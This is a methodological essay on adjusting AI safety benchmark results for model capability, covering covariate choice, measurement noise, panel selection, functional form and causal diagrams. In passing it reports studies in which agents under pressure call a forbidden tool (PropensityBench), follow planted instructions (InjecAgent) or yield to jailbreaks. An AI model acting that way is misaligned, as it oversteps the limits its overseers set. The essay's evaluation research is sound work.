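Item response theory needs each model's answer to each question, but published reports usually give only totals. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that AI benchmark data often differs from the human testing data that the standard estimators were designed for. Human tests may have thousands of test-takers, whereas AI evaluations have many questions and few models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested how much this matters by splitting their models into two halves. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised the figure to 68%.

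The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the models that have taken several of them, so a model doesn't need a score on all 41, and analysts can compare models released years apart. Coverage is less complete for small models because Epoch AI prioritises evaluating the most advanced ones. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by adding its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, but acknowledges that the index overestimates some models if their developers have optimised for particular benchmarks.

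An analyst who doubts that general capability is the right thing to adjust for can adjust for capability in a single domain instead. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the estimated difficulty of each benchmark but recalculates the models' capability using only benchmarks from that domain, such as software engineering or mathematics.

### Compute, votes and completed tasks

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When developers do not publish it, a common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Because compute is not measured with a test, refusals and training on benchmark questions cannot distort it. Its main problem is missing values. Ren and colleagues could obtain or estimate it for only 21 of their 26 chat models, and Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. Compute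 is also an input to training, so two developers can use the same amount and get models of different ability because one has better data or methods.

Ren and colleagues calculated their correlations with both covariates, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
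| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The two covariates give almost identical results when the relation is strong, but when it is weaker, switching to compute can remove a third of the correlation or nearly all of it. Some of the change may arise because five models have no compute estimate and so drop out of the panel.

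Human-preference ratings, such as LMArena's, cover many popular models, including closed ones, and reflect open-ended use better than exam questions do. But voters also reward style and may penalise refusals. If they do penalise refusals, the rating partly reflects the safety behaviour under study. A model that refuses more must then be better in other ways to earn the same rating, so two models with equal ratings but different refusal rates are not equally capable.

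*PropensityBench* relies on this covariate alone for its conclusion that capability is largely decoupled from safety. The benchmark gives an agent a safe tool and a forbidden tool that would both complete its task. The safe tool always returns an error, and messages put the agent under increasing pressure to finish. The PropensityScore, the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool, ranges from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The forbidden tool needs no input, so even a weak model can call it, and a low score is less likely to reflect incompetence than on many agent benchmarks.

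Across the 12 models, the Pearson correlation between the LMArena rating and the PropensityScore was about 0.10. The sign is uncertain because the main text describes a positive correlation with safety, while the figure's caption describes a positive correlation with the PropensityScore, which is higher for less safe models. Either way, 12 models are too few to rule out a relation. Even if they were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.50 to +0.64. A different covariate could also give a different answer. The study includes a competency score for how well each model uses the simulated tools, which is closer to the skill the scenarios require than a popularity rating is.

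Agentic task success, the share of ordinary tasks that a model completes as an agent, is a natural covariate for agent-safety benchmarks. The comparison of two phone agents with success rates near 53% relied on it. However, it has been measured for fewer models, and it depends partly on the software around the model, which controls what the agent sees and how often it can retry. If an agent fails ordinary tasks because it is too cautious, adjusting for task success would remove some of the caution that the safety test should measure.

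METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures agentic ability as a length of time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This unit is easier to interpret than an index point, but METR mostly tests the most advanced models, so a panel with many small open-weight models would have large gaps. Saturation is also a problem, because when a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, its horizon has to be extrapolated beyond the tasks that people have timed.

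### Is one number enough?

A single covariate is enough if models differ mainly in one general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how close this is to being true. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It estimates each missing score from the five most similar cases and then computes the principal components.

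The first component in Epoch AI's analysis captures about half of the variance in benchmark scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar (the largest range from 0.19 to 0.30), so it looks like general capability. Its share is lower than the 70.8% in the safetywashing study, but the benchmarks and models differ too much for the two figures to show a trend. Epoch AI also compared the size of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce. The first was far larger than chance would explain, the second was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise.

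The second component has positive weights on tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on a video test (−0.35) and very hard mathematics (−0.26). It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

This complicates comparisons between those two developers. Suppose that skill with tools raises the score on an agent-safety benchmark. A Claude model and an OpenAI model with the same general capability would tend to differ in that skill, so an analyst who adjusted only for general capability would attribute the resulting safety gap to the developer. Adding the second component as a covariate could correct this. But if few models from the two developers have similar values on it, the regression has to extrapolate, as it did with index C in the six-model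 example. There are also good reasons to leave out some covariates that predict safety well.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominance of the first component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, and the second component is only weak evidence for unrelated abilities. The difference matters for adjustment because, if abilities are separate and merely happen to improve together, a general index gives little information about the particular skill that a safety test requires, and it could badly misplace a new model that breaks the pattern.

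### Why a noisy covariate adjusts too little

Even a covariate that measures the right thing measures it with error, and the error does not simply cancel out. Suppose that the observed capability score is the true capability plus a random error, unrelated to both capability and safety. Let r be the share of the score's variance within the groups that comes from true capability. On average, the error leaves the numerator of the pooled slope unchanged but enlarges the denominator, which depends on the variance of capability, so in a large sample

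slope with noisy covariate = r × true slope

In the six-model example, the adjusted difference with index A was 12 − 0.4 × 20 = +4. If r is 0.5, the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the adjusted difference rises to 12 − 0.2 × 20 = +8. The method looks twice as effective, although the models have not changed.

One can reproduce the effect by replacing the untreated models' scores of 10, 20 and 30 with 15.8, 8.5 and 35.8, and the treated models' scores of 30, 40 and 50 with 35.8, 28.5 and 55.8. The group means are still 20 and 40, but the variance within each group has doubled. Apart from rounding, the regression gives +8.

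The same calculation for all three indexes shows when noise does the most damage:

| Share of signal (r) | Index A | Index B | Index C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +10 | −2 |
| 0.8 | +5.6 | +10.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | +8 | +11 | +5 |
| 0 | +12 | +12 | +12 |

As r falls, every estimate moves towards the raw difference of 12. The estimate using index B hardly changes because the groups are nearly equal on that index and need little adjustment. With index C, on which the groups are far apart, the estimate changes sign once r drops below about 0.86, making a slightly harmful method look helpful.

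The relevant reliability, r, is the one within the groups, and it can be low even for a careful index. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI of 147.06, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is just under 1 point. In groups whose true capabilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, r would be about 0.96, and the noise would hardly matter. In groups of closely matched frontier models with a standard deviation of 1 point, r would be about 0.5. The interval covers only the uncertainty in estimating the index. If the safety test depends on planning or tool use, the mismatch between that skill and general capability adds further error, which may differ systematically between the groups.

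An analyst who knows r can divide the observed slope by it, which turns 0.2 back into 0.4. Usually r is uncertain, so it would be better to report the adjusted difference for several plausible values of r. Averaging several tests also helps if their errors are independent. Running many specifications with different noisy covariates doesn't help, because each one adjusts too little, so the estimates can agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

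### Safety scores also mix several traits

The outcome has a similar problem to the covariate, since benchmarks described as safety benchmarks do not all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They applied item response theory to each benchmark, treating a safe response as a correct answer. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then looked for a few underlying traits, called factors, that could explain the correlations between the eight results.

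One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The paper uses three factors, which it names refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledges that the choice between two and three is not clear-cut. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated with those two at between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses more of everything scores higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third. Averaging them hides this trade-off. If two scores have the same variance and a correlation of −0.7, their average has only 15% of that variance, so models that behave very differently end up with nearly the same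 average safety score.

In *SSP-Bench* (2026), an aggregate of nine safety tests had a rank correlation of −0.04 with a benchmark that generates new harmful prompts and scores refusals. All of the aggregate's refusal tests correlated positively with that benchmark, but its content-moderation tests correlated negatively. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family were safe on 98–99% of the generated prompts but scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests. According to the paper, models that refuse so often produce little text for the moderation classifiers to flag, which lowers their scores.

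Ai2's BenchMIRT is directly relevant to adjustment because it analyzes capability and safety benchmarks together. It applies a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six testing general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. Without labels for the two groups of benchmarks, it recovered two dimensions that Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. This result depends on which benchmarks are included, and all 100 models analyzed date from March 2025 or earlier.

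BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators commonly count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at only −0.06 with the safety dimension. To answer its questions, a model often has to keep track of who did what in a short story. HarmBench showed the opposite pattern, with 0.32 for reasoning and −0.90 for safety. (The minus sign presumably means only that low values on this dimension are the safe ones, since the direction of a statistical dimension is arbitrary.)

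The squared correlation between a benchmark's scores and general reasoning shows roughly how much of the variance across these models a linear capability adjustment would remove. It is about 72% for BBQ, about 79% for WMDP and about 10% for HarmBench. Adjusting for reasoning therefore leaves most of the differences between models on HarmBench but only a small remainder on BBQ, where noise then has more influence.

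Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise evaluators to report distinct abilities separately when benchmarks diverge in this way, and to justify the weights in any combined score. This advice is even more important for a specification curve. An analyst might list HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard as two options for measuring "safety", but a method that makes models stricter should raise one score and lower the other. The curve would then cross zero because it combines two estimands, even if every estimate were exactly right.

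## Which models should be included, and what shape should the relation take?

Changing the panel of models sometimes changes the question being asked. One way to check is to write out the claim in full, including the kind of models it concerns, and see whether it still fairly describes the analysis after swapping the panel. If it does, the choice of panel was arbitrary and both panels belong in the same specification curve. If the claim needs rewriting, the new panel covers a different population and should have its own curve.

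By this test, choosing between base and chat models changes the population. Most safety training happens after the base model is finished, so a finding about one kind may not hold for the other. Ren and colleagues reported the two kinds separately. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models trained to follow instructions. A study could also pair each base model with the chat model built from it, but the difference between them would reflect all the later training, not just one safety method.

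Restricting the panel to open-weight or closed-weight models changes the population too. In practice, though, a difference between populations can be hard to distinguish from the influence of one or two odd models. *XL-SafetyBench* compares how often jailbreaks succeed against ten widely used models with how often the same models notice a local taboo hidden in an ordinary request. The correlation is −0.74, so models that resist attacks tend to notice taboos. Among the seven closed-weight models it is only −0.27 and not significant, and the paper attributes the stronger figure largely to the three open-weight models. The published averages for each model make it possible to check other panels:

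| Panel | Models | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | −0.74 | −0.66 |
| Without the three open-weight models | 7 | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| Without Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Large-3 | 8 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Without Grok-4.20 | 9 | −0.86 | −0.78 |

The third open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, hardly affects the result. The other two do, because more than 90% of attacks succeed against them and they notice fewer than 15% of the taboos. The −0.27 can therefore be described as a weak relation among closed-weight models or as a weak relation once the two worst models are removed. Removing the two worst models is an outlier rule that selects models by the scores under study. Grok-4.20 is arguably just as odd, since it resists most attacks but notices few taboos, and dropping it instead makes the relation stronger. A better reason to exclude a model is one that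 would apply whatever its safety score, such as a misconfigured prompt format. Without such a reason, it seems safer to keep the model and add a specification that gives extreme scores less influence.

Developers also release many versions and sizes of one model. In the original panel of Wang and colleagues, six of the 22 models came from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. An analysis that includes every version describes the models on offer and gives prolific developers more weight, while one that includes a single model per family describes families. If it is unclear which of these a claim is about, the choice between them is arbitrary, and so is the choice of which version to keep (the newest, the largest or the most used). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports typical correlations of 0.68 to 0.78 within families on MMLU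 and a harder variant of it, so forty related models provide less information than forty unrelated ones.

Moving the start of the release window by a month or two is usually an arbitrary choice, but moving it by two years is not, because training practices change in that time. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after, and their main findings held in both groups. Those findings are about correlations between benchmarks, however, and the choice of window has more effect on a difference between treated and untreated models. If a safety method is recent, the models trained with it are mostly new and capable, so a wide window compares them with an untreated group full of old, weak models.

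Many recent models can spend more or less computation on reasoning, so one model can have several scores. Models at their default setting are a different population from models at their highest setting. The covariate and the safety test should normally use the same setting, but even then the covariate may miss the difference between settings. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning brings little or no gain on questions that depend on knowledge. If an analyst measures capability with MMLU and safety with an agent benchmark, more reasoning may change the agent's behavior without changing its capability score, and the adjustment will then treat the two settings as equally capable.

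### Missing and unusable answers

Wang and colleagues excluded Qwen3-32B from their analysis of R-Judge because they required at least 90% valid output and the software could not interpret 21% of the model's answers. A 75% threshold would have kept it in. Such thresholds are arbitrary, and a specification curve can include several.

On InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow planted instructions, they kept all 22 models and scored only the valid answers. The share of valid answers ranged from 38.7% to 100%, so these scores describe only how a model behaves when its output is usable. They therefore also computed bounds on overall behavior by counting every invalid answer first as safe and then as a successful attack. These bounds can be wide. If a model gave valid answers 38.7% of the time and resisted the attack in 80% of those cases, its resistance over all cases could be anywhere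 from 31% to 92%.

Answers are rarely missing at random. *XL-SafetyBench* also tested 27 models built for particular countries and excluded 167 of their 12,150 answers to jailbreaks. One small French model, CroissantLLM, accounted for 100 of the exclusions, mostly because the prompts were too long for it. The main result for these models was a correlation of −0.81 between attack success and the rate of irrelevant or incoherent answers. Counting all the excluded answers as successful attacks changed it only slightly, to −0.79.

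Whether to keep CroissantLLM in the panel is a larger decision. Attacks succeeded against it only 8% of the time, but 63% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and it scored 21.6% on a four-option knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Requiring a minimum capability would exclude such models. It would also narrow the population to models that can do what an attacker asks, which is probably the population most readers have in mind.

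Formatting failures can also distort the covariate. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks that required a free-text answer to match a label exactly, because their model rankings on those benchmarks correlated at only 0.25 with an earlier evaluation, compared with 0.74 on ten other benchmarks. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong format looks less capable than it is. If safety normally rises with capability, the adjustment then predicts too low a safety score for that model, which makes it look safer than it should.

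### Within and between developers

Suppose three developers have three models each. The first developer's models have capability scores of 10, 20 and 30 and safety scores of 54, 52 and 50. The second's have capability scores of 30, 40 and 50 and safety scores of 64, 62 and 60. The third's have capability scores of 50, 60 and 70 and safety scores of 74, 72 and 70. Within each developer's models, safety falls by 2 points for every 10-point increase in capability, a slope of −0.2. Across the three developers' averages, however, safety rises by 10 points for every 20-point increase in capability, a slope of +0.5.

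A regression on all nine models that ignores the developers gives a slope of +0.36. This is a weighted average of the two slopes, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−0.2), where the weights are the shares of the variation in capability between and within developers. Adding developers or versions changes the weights, so the pooled slope can change even if the other two slopes stay the same.

Developer fixed effects give each developer its own intercept in the regression. This yields the same slope, here −0.2, as subtracting each developer's average from its models' capability and safety scores before fitting the line. Anything that a developer's models share, such as a content policy or a large safety team, drops out of the comparison. The slope therefore measures how safety varies with capability among models from the same developer, which is a different estimand from how it varies between developers.

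Fixed effects can also make a group difference impossible to estimate. If each developer uses a safety method on all of its models or on none, the subtraction removes the method's effect along with everything else that sets the developer apart. Only developers with both treated and untreated models contribute to the estimate. Developers with a single model also don't help estimate the slope. *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (2026), a study in another field, lost one of its seven families for that reason when it split a correlation into between-family and within-family parts. One of its measures correlated at 0.677 across the family averages and at 0.235 within families.

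Noise in the capability index is a bigger problem after each developer's average is subtracted, because the subtraction removes much of the real variation in capability but leaves the noise. Suppose capability has a standard deviation of 5 points across the panel but only 2 points within each developer. If real differences in capability account for 96% of the index's variance before the subtraction, they account for about 80% after it.

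In Wang and colleagues' enlarged panel, six developers had at least four models each. Within these developers, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and +0.26 for jailbreaks. These averages were similar to the correlations across the whole panel, which were −0.16 and +0.34. With so few models per developer, it is hard to know whether the direction of the relation really differs between developers.

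*XL-SafetyBench* is the best example of how much a subtraction can change the results, although it removes the averages of models and languages, not of developers. The correlation of knowledge scores with attack success went from −0.47 to −0.03, and their correlation with the rate at which models notice the hidden taboos went from +0.84 to +0.23. Much of the +0.84 reflects differences between whole models and between languages, and a model is only slightly better at noticing taboos in the languages where it is unusually knowledgeable. Without the subtraction, a reader might conclude that cultural sensitivity is little more than general knowledge.

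Each knowledge score comes from 500 questions and has a margin of error of about 3 points, while the languages' averages span less than 5 points, from 84.4% for Korean to 89.2% for English. After the subtraction, much of the remaining variation in knowledge may be noise, which pulls correlations towards zero, so the −0.03 is only weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference within a model.

### Points, odds and ranks

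A straight line assumes that ten more points of capability always go with the same change in safety. Most safety scores are percentages, so the assumption has to fail somewhere before 0% or 100%. The common alternative is to fit the line to the logit of the safety rate p:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction in brackets is the odds. A rise from 50% to 55% takes the odds from 1 to 1.22, an odds ratio of 1.22. A rise from 90% to 95% takes them from 9 to 19, an odds ratio of 2.11. Both rises are 5 points, but the first removes a tenth of the unsafe responses and the second removes half. Two groups whose scores rise in parallel on one scale generally won't on the other.

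Real data can show the same disagreement. *XL-SafetyBench* compares attacks on topics that are the same in every country with attacks on topics specific to one country. For Grok-4.20 the success rate rises from 28.4% to 32.7%, and for Mistral-Large-3 from 98.7% to 98.9%. The first change is about twenty times the second in percentage points, but the odds ratios are nearly equal, at 1.22 and 1.18. With 2,250 prompts of each kind, though, the change for Mistral-Large-3 is only four or five responses, so the logit magnifies a difference that could easily be chance.

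The logit is also undefined at 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each model's count. A perfect score then becomes a logit of 4.6 on a test with 50 prompts and 6.9 on a test with 500, so the value depends on the number of prompts. A regression on the counts of safe and unsafe responses doesn't need this correction. Either way, the analyst has to convert the result back into points at a stated level of capability before plotting it beside the other results.

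Using ranks assumes only that safety moves in one direction as capability rises. It reduces the influence of extreme scores but doesn't remove it, as the last column of the table of panels shows, and it treats a 3-point gap between neighbours the same as a 30-point gap. A flexible curve, such as a quadratic, can fit a relation that bends or changes direction. It needs more models, because a quadratic passes exactly through any three points at different capabilities, and the data barely constrain it beyond the most capable model.

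A regression can also allow a different slope for each group, but then the adjusted difference varies with capability. With index A from the invented example, the untreated models follow the line 46 + 0.4 × capability. If the treated models had scored 62, 68 and 74, they would follow the line 44 + 0.6 × capability, and the method's advantage would be 2 points at a capability of 20, 4 points at 30 and 8 points at 50. Both groups have a model only at 30, so the difference can be observed directly only at that level.

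### Ceilings, narrow ranges and extrapolation

When a test is too easy, the safest models all score the maximum. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak resistance with a single attack template, and 11 of 22 models refused every request. After adjustment for capability, the scores correlated at +0.50 with safety on AgentHarm. When they averaged scores across three templates, no model scored the maximum and the correlation was +0.72. Breaking the ties probably explains part of the increase, but the extra templates are also different attacks, so comparing the two correlations doesn't isolate the effect of the ties.

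A ceiling affects an adjusted difference by lowering the average of the group that reaches it and by flattening the slope, which reduces the adjustment. If the safety test in the six-model example had a maximum score of 64, the treated models would score 62, 64 and 64 instead of 62, 66 and 70. The raw difference would fall from 12 to 9.3 and the slope from 0.4 to 0.25.

| Invented index | Adjusted difference without a ceiling | With a ceiling at 64 |
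|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4.3 |
| B | +10 | +8.1 |
| C | −2 | +0.6 |

The two errors happen to cancel with index A. The method looks worse than it is with B, and the sign changes with C. No choice of covariate fixes this, and neither does using ranks, because tied models stay tied. Desai and colleagues dealt with it by dropping four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one.

Including only models of similar capability can lower the correlation between capability and safety even when the underlying relation is unchanged. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across a broad panel, and an analyst keeps only recent frontier models, which vary half as much in capability. If the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.35. It would be a mistake to report this as a weakening relation. For the same number of models, the slope's standard error also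 doubles, which makes any adjusted difference that relies on the slope less certain.

Functional form matters most at capability levels where one group has no models. For example, three untreated models with capabilities of 10, 20 and 30 have safety rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, and one treated model with a capability of 40 has a rate of 97%. A straight line through the untreated models' rates predicts 110% at a capability of 40, so the method appears to lower the safety rate by 13 points. A straight line fitted to their logits predicts 96.1%, so the method appears to raise it by about 1 point. The first line is clearly wrong because a rate can't exceed 100%, but if all the rates were half as high, it would predict a plausible 55% and the error would be harder to notice.

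The usual precaution is to compare the groups only over the capability range they share. This rule selects models by capability, not safety, so it doesn't favour either answer. But it can leave very few models (two, with index A), and the claim then covers only models in that range.

### The inverse-scaling dispute

The range of models and the shape of the relation can together determine a conclusion, as an argument about larger models shows. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. The organisers tested the 11 prize-winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions, on several series of models, with training compute from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. One winning task inserts "not" into multiple-choice questions, such as "A beagle is not a type of…", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small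 models guess, but in many series, models trained with more than about 10²² operations score worse than chance, apparently because they ignore the "not".

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are capable enough to be misled by an easier task hidden in the question, while the largest can ignore it. They call this explanation speculative. The curves are also weak evidence for any particular shape, because each has only four PaLM models and the upturn can depend on the largest one.

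McKenzie and colleagues replied that on three of the U-shaped tasks, including the one with "not", the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. Wei and colleagues also say that the largest model often scores close to or below the smallest. The two groups largely agreed on the data but disagreed over whether to compare the two ends of the curve or to follow its last stretch. A straight line fitted to a U can fall, stay flat or rise, depending on how many small and large models are in the panel. In a capability adjustment, that line would predict scores that are too high for the models in the middle, so a safety method used mainly on those models would look harmful.

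Results depended on the prompt as well as model size. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, the performance trends on the four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat. Trends can also reverse for the worse, as on a winning task about planted instructions, where performance first improved with scale and then declined. GPT-4, which came later, did well on some of the tasks but still did poorly on one that asks for a changed ending to a famous quotation.

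Later work found that the shape can depend on which questions the analyst pools. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then improved steadily. At smaller scales the two patterns cancelled out, so average performance stayed flat.

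Inverse scaling also persists on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark, and finds it within the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, so differences between developers cannot fully explain it. The reported effect is very large, but it is averaged over problems selected because larger models did worse on them, and some will have been selected by chance. Testing new models on the same problems would give a fairer estimate of the effect's size.

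Researchers have also studied how performance changes with the length of a model's reasoning, rather than its size. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. On tasks like these, a panel of models run at the highest reasoning setting could show a different relation from the same models run at their default settings.

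## What makes a specification defensible?

A specification curve is informative only if all its specifications estimate the same quantity. Otherwise its spread mixes conflicting answers to one question with correct answers to different questions, and readers cannot tell them apart from the plot. Most of these problems come from the choice of covariates. Replacing one capability index with another may only change how capability is measured, but it may also change the question from how much a safety method helps to how much it helps apart from its effect on capability.

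Simonsohn and colleagues intended their method for arbitrary choices about measurement and procedure. They consider disputes about covariates usually conceptual, because people disagree about what a theory allows an analyst to hold constant. In a 2018 version of their article, they advised keeping the choice of covariates out of robustness tests in most cases. Yet their own hurricane analysis included specifications with and without a control for year, so the boundary between arbitrary and conceptual choices is hard to draw, even for them.

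### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, complain that researchers often call a choice arbitrary without giving any argument. Their test is whether someone who had not seen the results would expect the options to give practically the same answer. Options can fail it because they measure the concept unequally well, estimate different effects, or differ greatly in precision. Each decision then falls into one of three types:

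| Type of decision | What the analyst can say in advance | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E (equivalent) | The options should give practically the same answer | Put them all in one curve |
| N (not equivalent) | Some options suit the question better than others | Keep the better ones; analyze the rest separately if they answer another question of interest |
| U (uncertain) | Nobody can show whether the options are equivalent, or which is better | Run them separately and treat the comparison as exploratory |

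Choosing how to measure an ability is a simple example of a Type N decision. If four tests each correlate at 0.60 with an ability and share nothing else, their average correlates with it at 0.83. A curve that treats the four tests and their average as equally good options includes four that the analyst knew were worse.

Each decision that includes a clearly worse option reduces the share of defensible specifications. Five decisions with two options each produce 32 specifications. If one option is clearly better for every decision, only one specification (3%) uses the best option throughout. With three options per decision, the share is 0.4%, so the median of the curve mostly describes analyses that nobody would have defended individually.

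Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrate the danger with simulated data on 300 people, in which each standard deviation of inflammation directly raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations. They first combined every option they could think of: 19 ways to measure inflammation from four biomarkers, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers. This gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01 and only 27% of the estimates were significant, so most readers would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

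They then examined each decision and kept two ways of combining the biomarkers and three outlier rules. The only covariate they remained unsure about was fatigue, so they ran one curve of six specifications without it and another with it. Without fatigue, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, a little below 0.20 because the biomarkers are imperfect measures. With fatigue, they lay between −0.04 and 0.01. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both caused fatigue, so leaving it out was correct. But a rival account, in which inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression, would have fitted the data equally well.

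The simulation shows that pruning specifications can turn a confusing curve into a clear disagreement about one variable. Because it was designed to make this point, it can't be used to estimate how often large multiverses hide real effects.

Short and colleagues distinguish defensible specifications from equivalent ones. A specification is defensible if reviewers could accept it as the only analysis in an article, but two defensible specifications may still measure different things. In one of their examples, a personality score is computed either as the mean of the answers or as the first principal component. Capability composites can be computed in the same two ways, but the choice may matter less there. The weights in Epoch AI's first component are fairly similar, so a plain average should rank the models in nearly the same order.

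In their view, how far to prune depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why published studies disagree may want every defensible analysis, while someone estimating one effect needs equivalent ones. They also report that researchers still disagree about covariates. Some treat covariates like any other analytic choice, particularly in observational research, where the right set is rarely certain. Other researchers object to the word "equivalent", because any change in processing alters the data, or would prefer a sliding scale to three types.

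### A causal diagram for safety training

To decide whether a covariate changes the question, an analyst needs a view of what causes what. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use diagrams in which an arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. They call a covariate a good control if including it reduces bias in the estimated effect, a bad control if it increases bias, and a neutral control if it does neither. Capability can have any of these roles:

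| Role of capability | Diagram | What adjusting for capability does |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | training ← capability → safety | Removes an association that training did not cause |
| Mediator | training → capability → safety | Removes the part of training's effect that runs through capability |
| Collider | training → capability ← safety | Creates an association that training did not cause |

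The collider is the least intuitive case. Suppose a capability benchmark includes questions about dangerous biology and marks every refusal as wrong. Caution, the trait the safety test is meant to measure, then lowers the capability score. If safety training also makes models slightly worse at ordinary questions, the score is a collider because both training and caution affect it. Two models may have equal capability scores because one refuses more and the other knows less, so comparing them distorts the estimated effect of training.

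A covariate of this kind can predict safety very well, so predictive power is a poor reason to include it. Cinelli and colleagues allow one use for such a covariate. If it is purely an effect of the outcome, and training influences it only through that outcome, adjusting for it still gives a valid test of whether training has any effect, but generally biases the estimated size of a real effect.

The diagrams also give a reason to doubt the hurricane curve. Because all hurricanes before 1979 had names of one sex, a hurricane's year partly determined how feminine its name was. If deaths also changed over time for other reasons, year is a confounder and the specifications that omit it are worse. Those include every specification in which masculine names looked deadlier, so an analyst who followed Del Giudice and Gangestad might have left those off the curve.

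### Three cases

Safety training usually comes after most of a model's general training, so "at equal capability" can refer to capability either before or after safety training.

Developers may try a new safety method first on their strongest base models. If stronger base models also tend to score higher on the safety test, capability measured before safety training is a confounder and belongs in the regression. This is still true when a hidden common cause, such as a large research budget, leads a company both to adopt the method and to build stronger base models. Adjusting for base capability blocks the budget's influence on safety scores through capability, but not through other routes such as longer testing.

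A covariate measured before the training can still be a bad control. Suppose companies all adopt the method around the same date, and the date has no other connection with safety. Adjusting for release date would remove much of the variation in who uses the method. A larger share of the remaining variation would then come from hidden differences between companies, which would increase any bias they cause. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

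When training lowers a model's capability, analyses that adjust for capability measured after training estimate a different effect from analyses that don't, so the two do not belong in one specification curve. Suppose a method lowers capability by 10 points, each point lost lowers safety by 0.4 points, and the method adds 6 points of safety by other means. Its total effect on safety is 6 − 4 = +2. Adjusting for capability after training gives +6, the direct effect, which is the effect with capability held fixed. Both numbers are correct, but a company deciding whether to apply the method to its next model needs the +2, while a researcher asking whether the method does anything besides change capability needs the +6.

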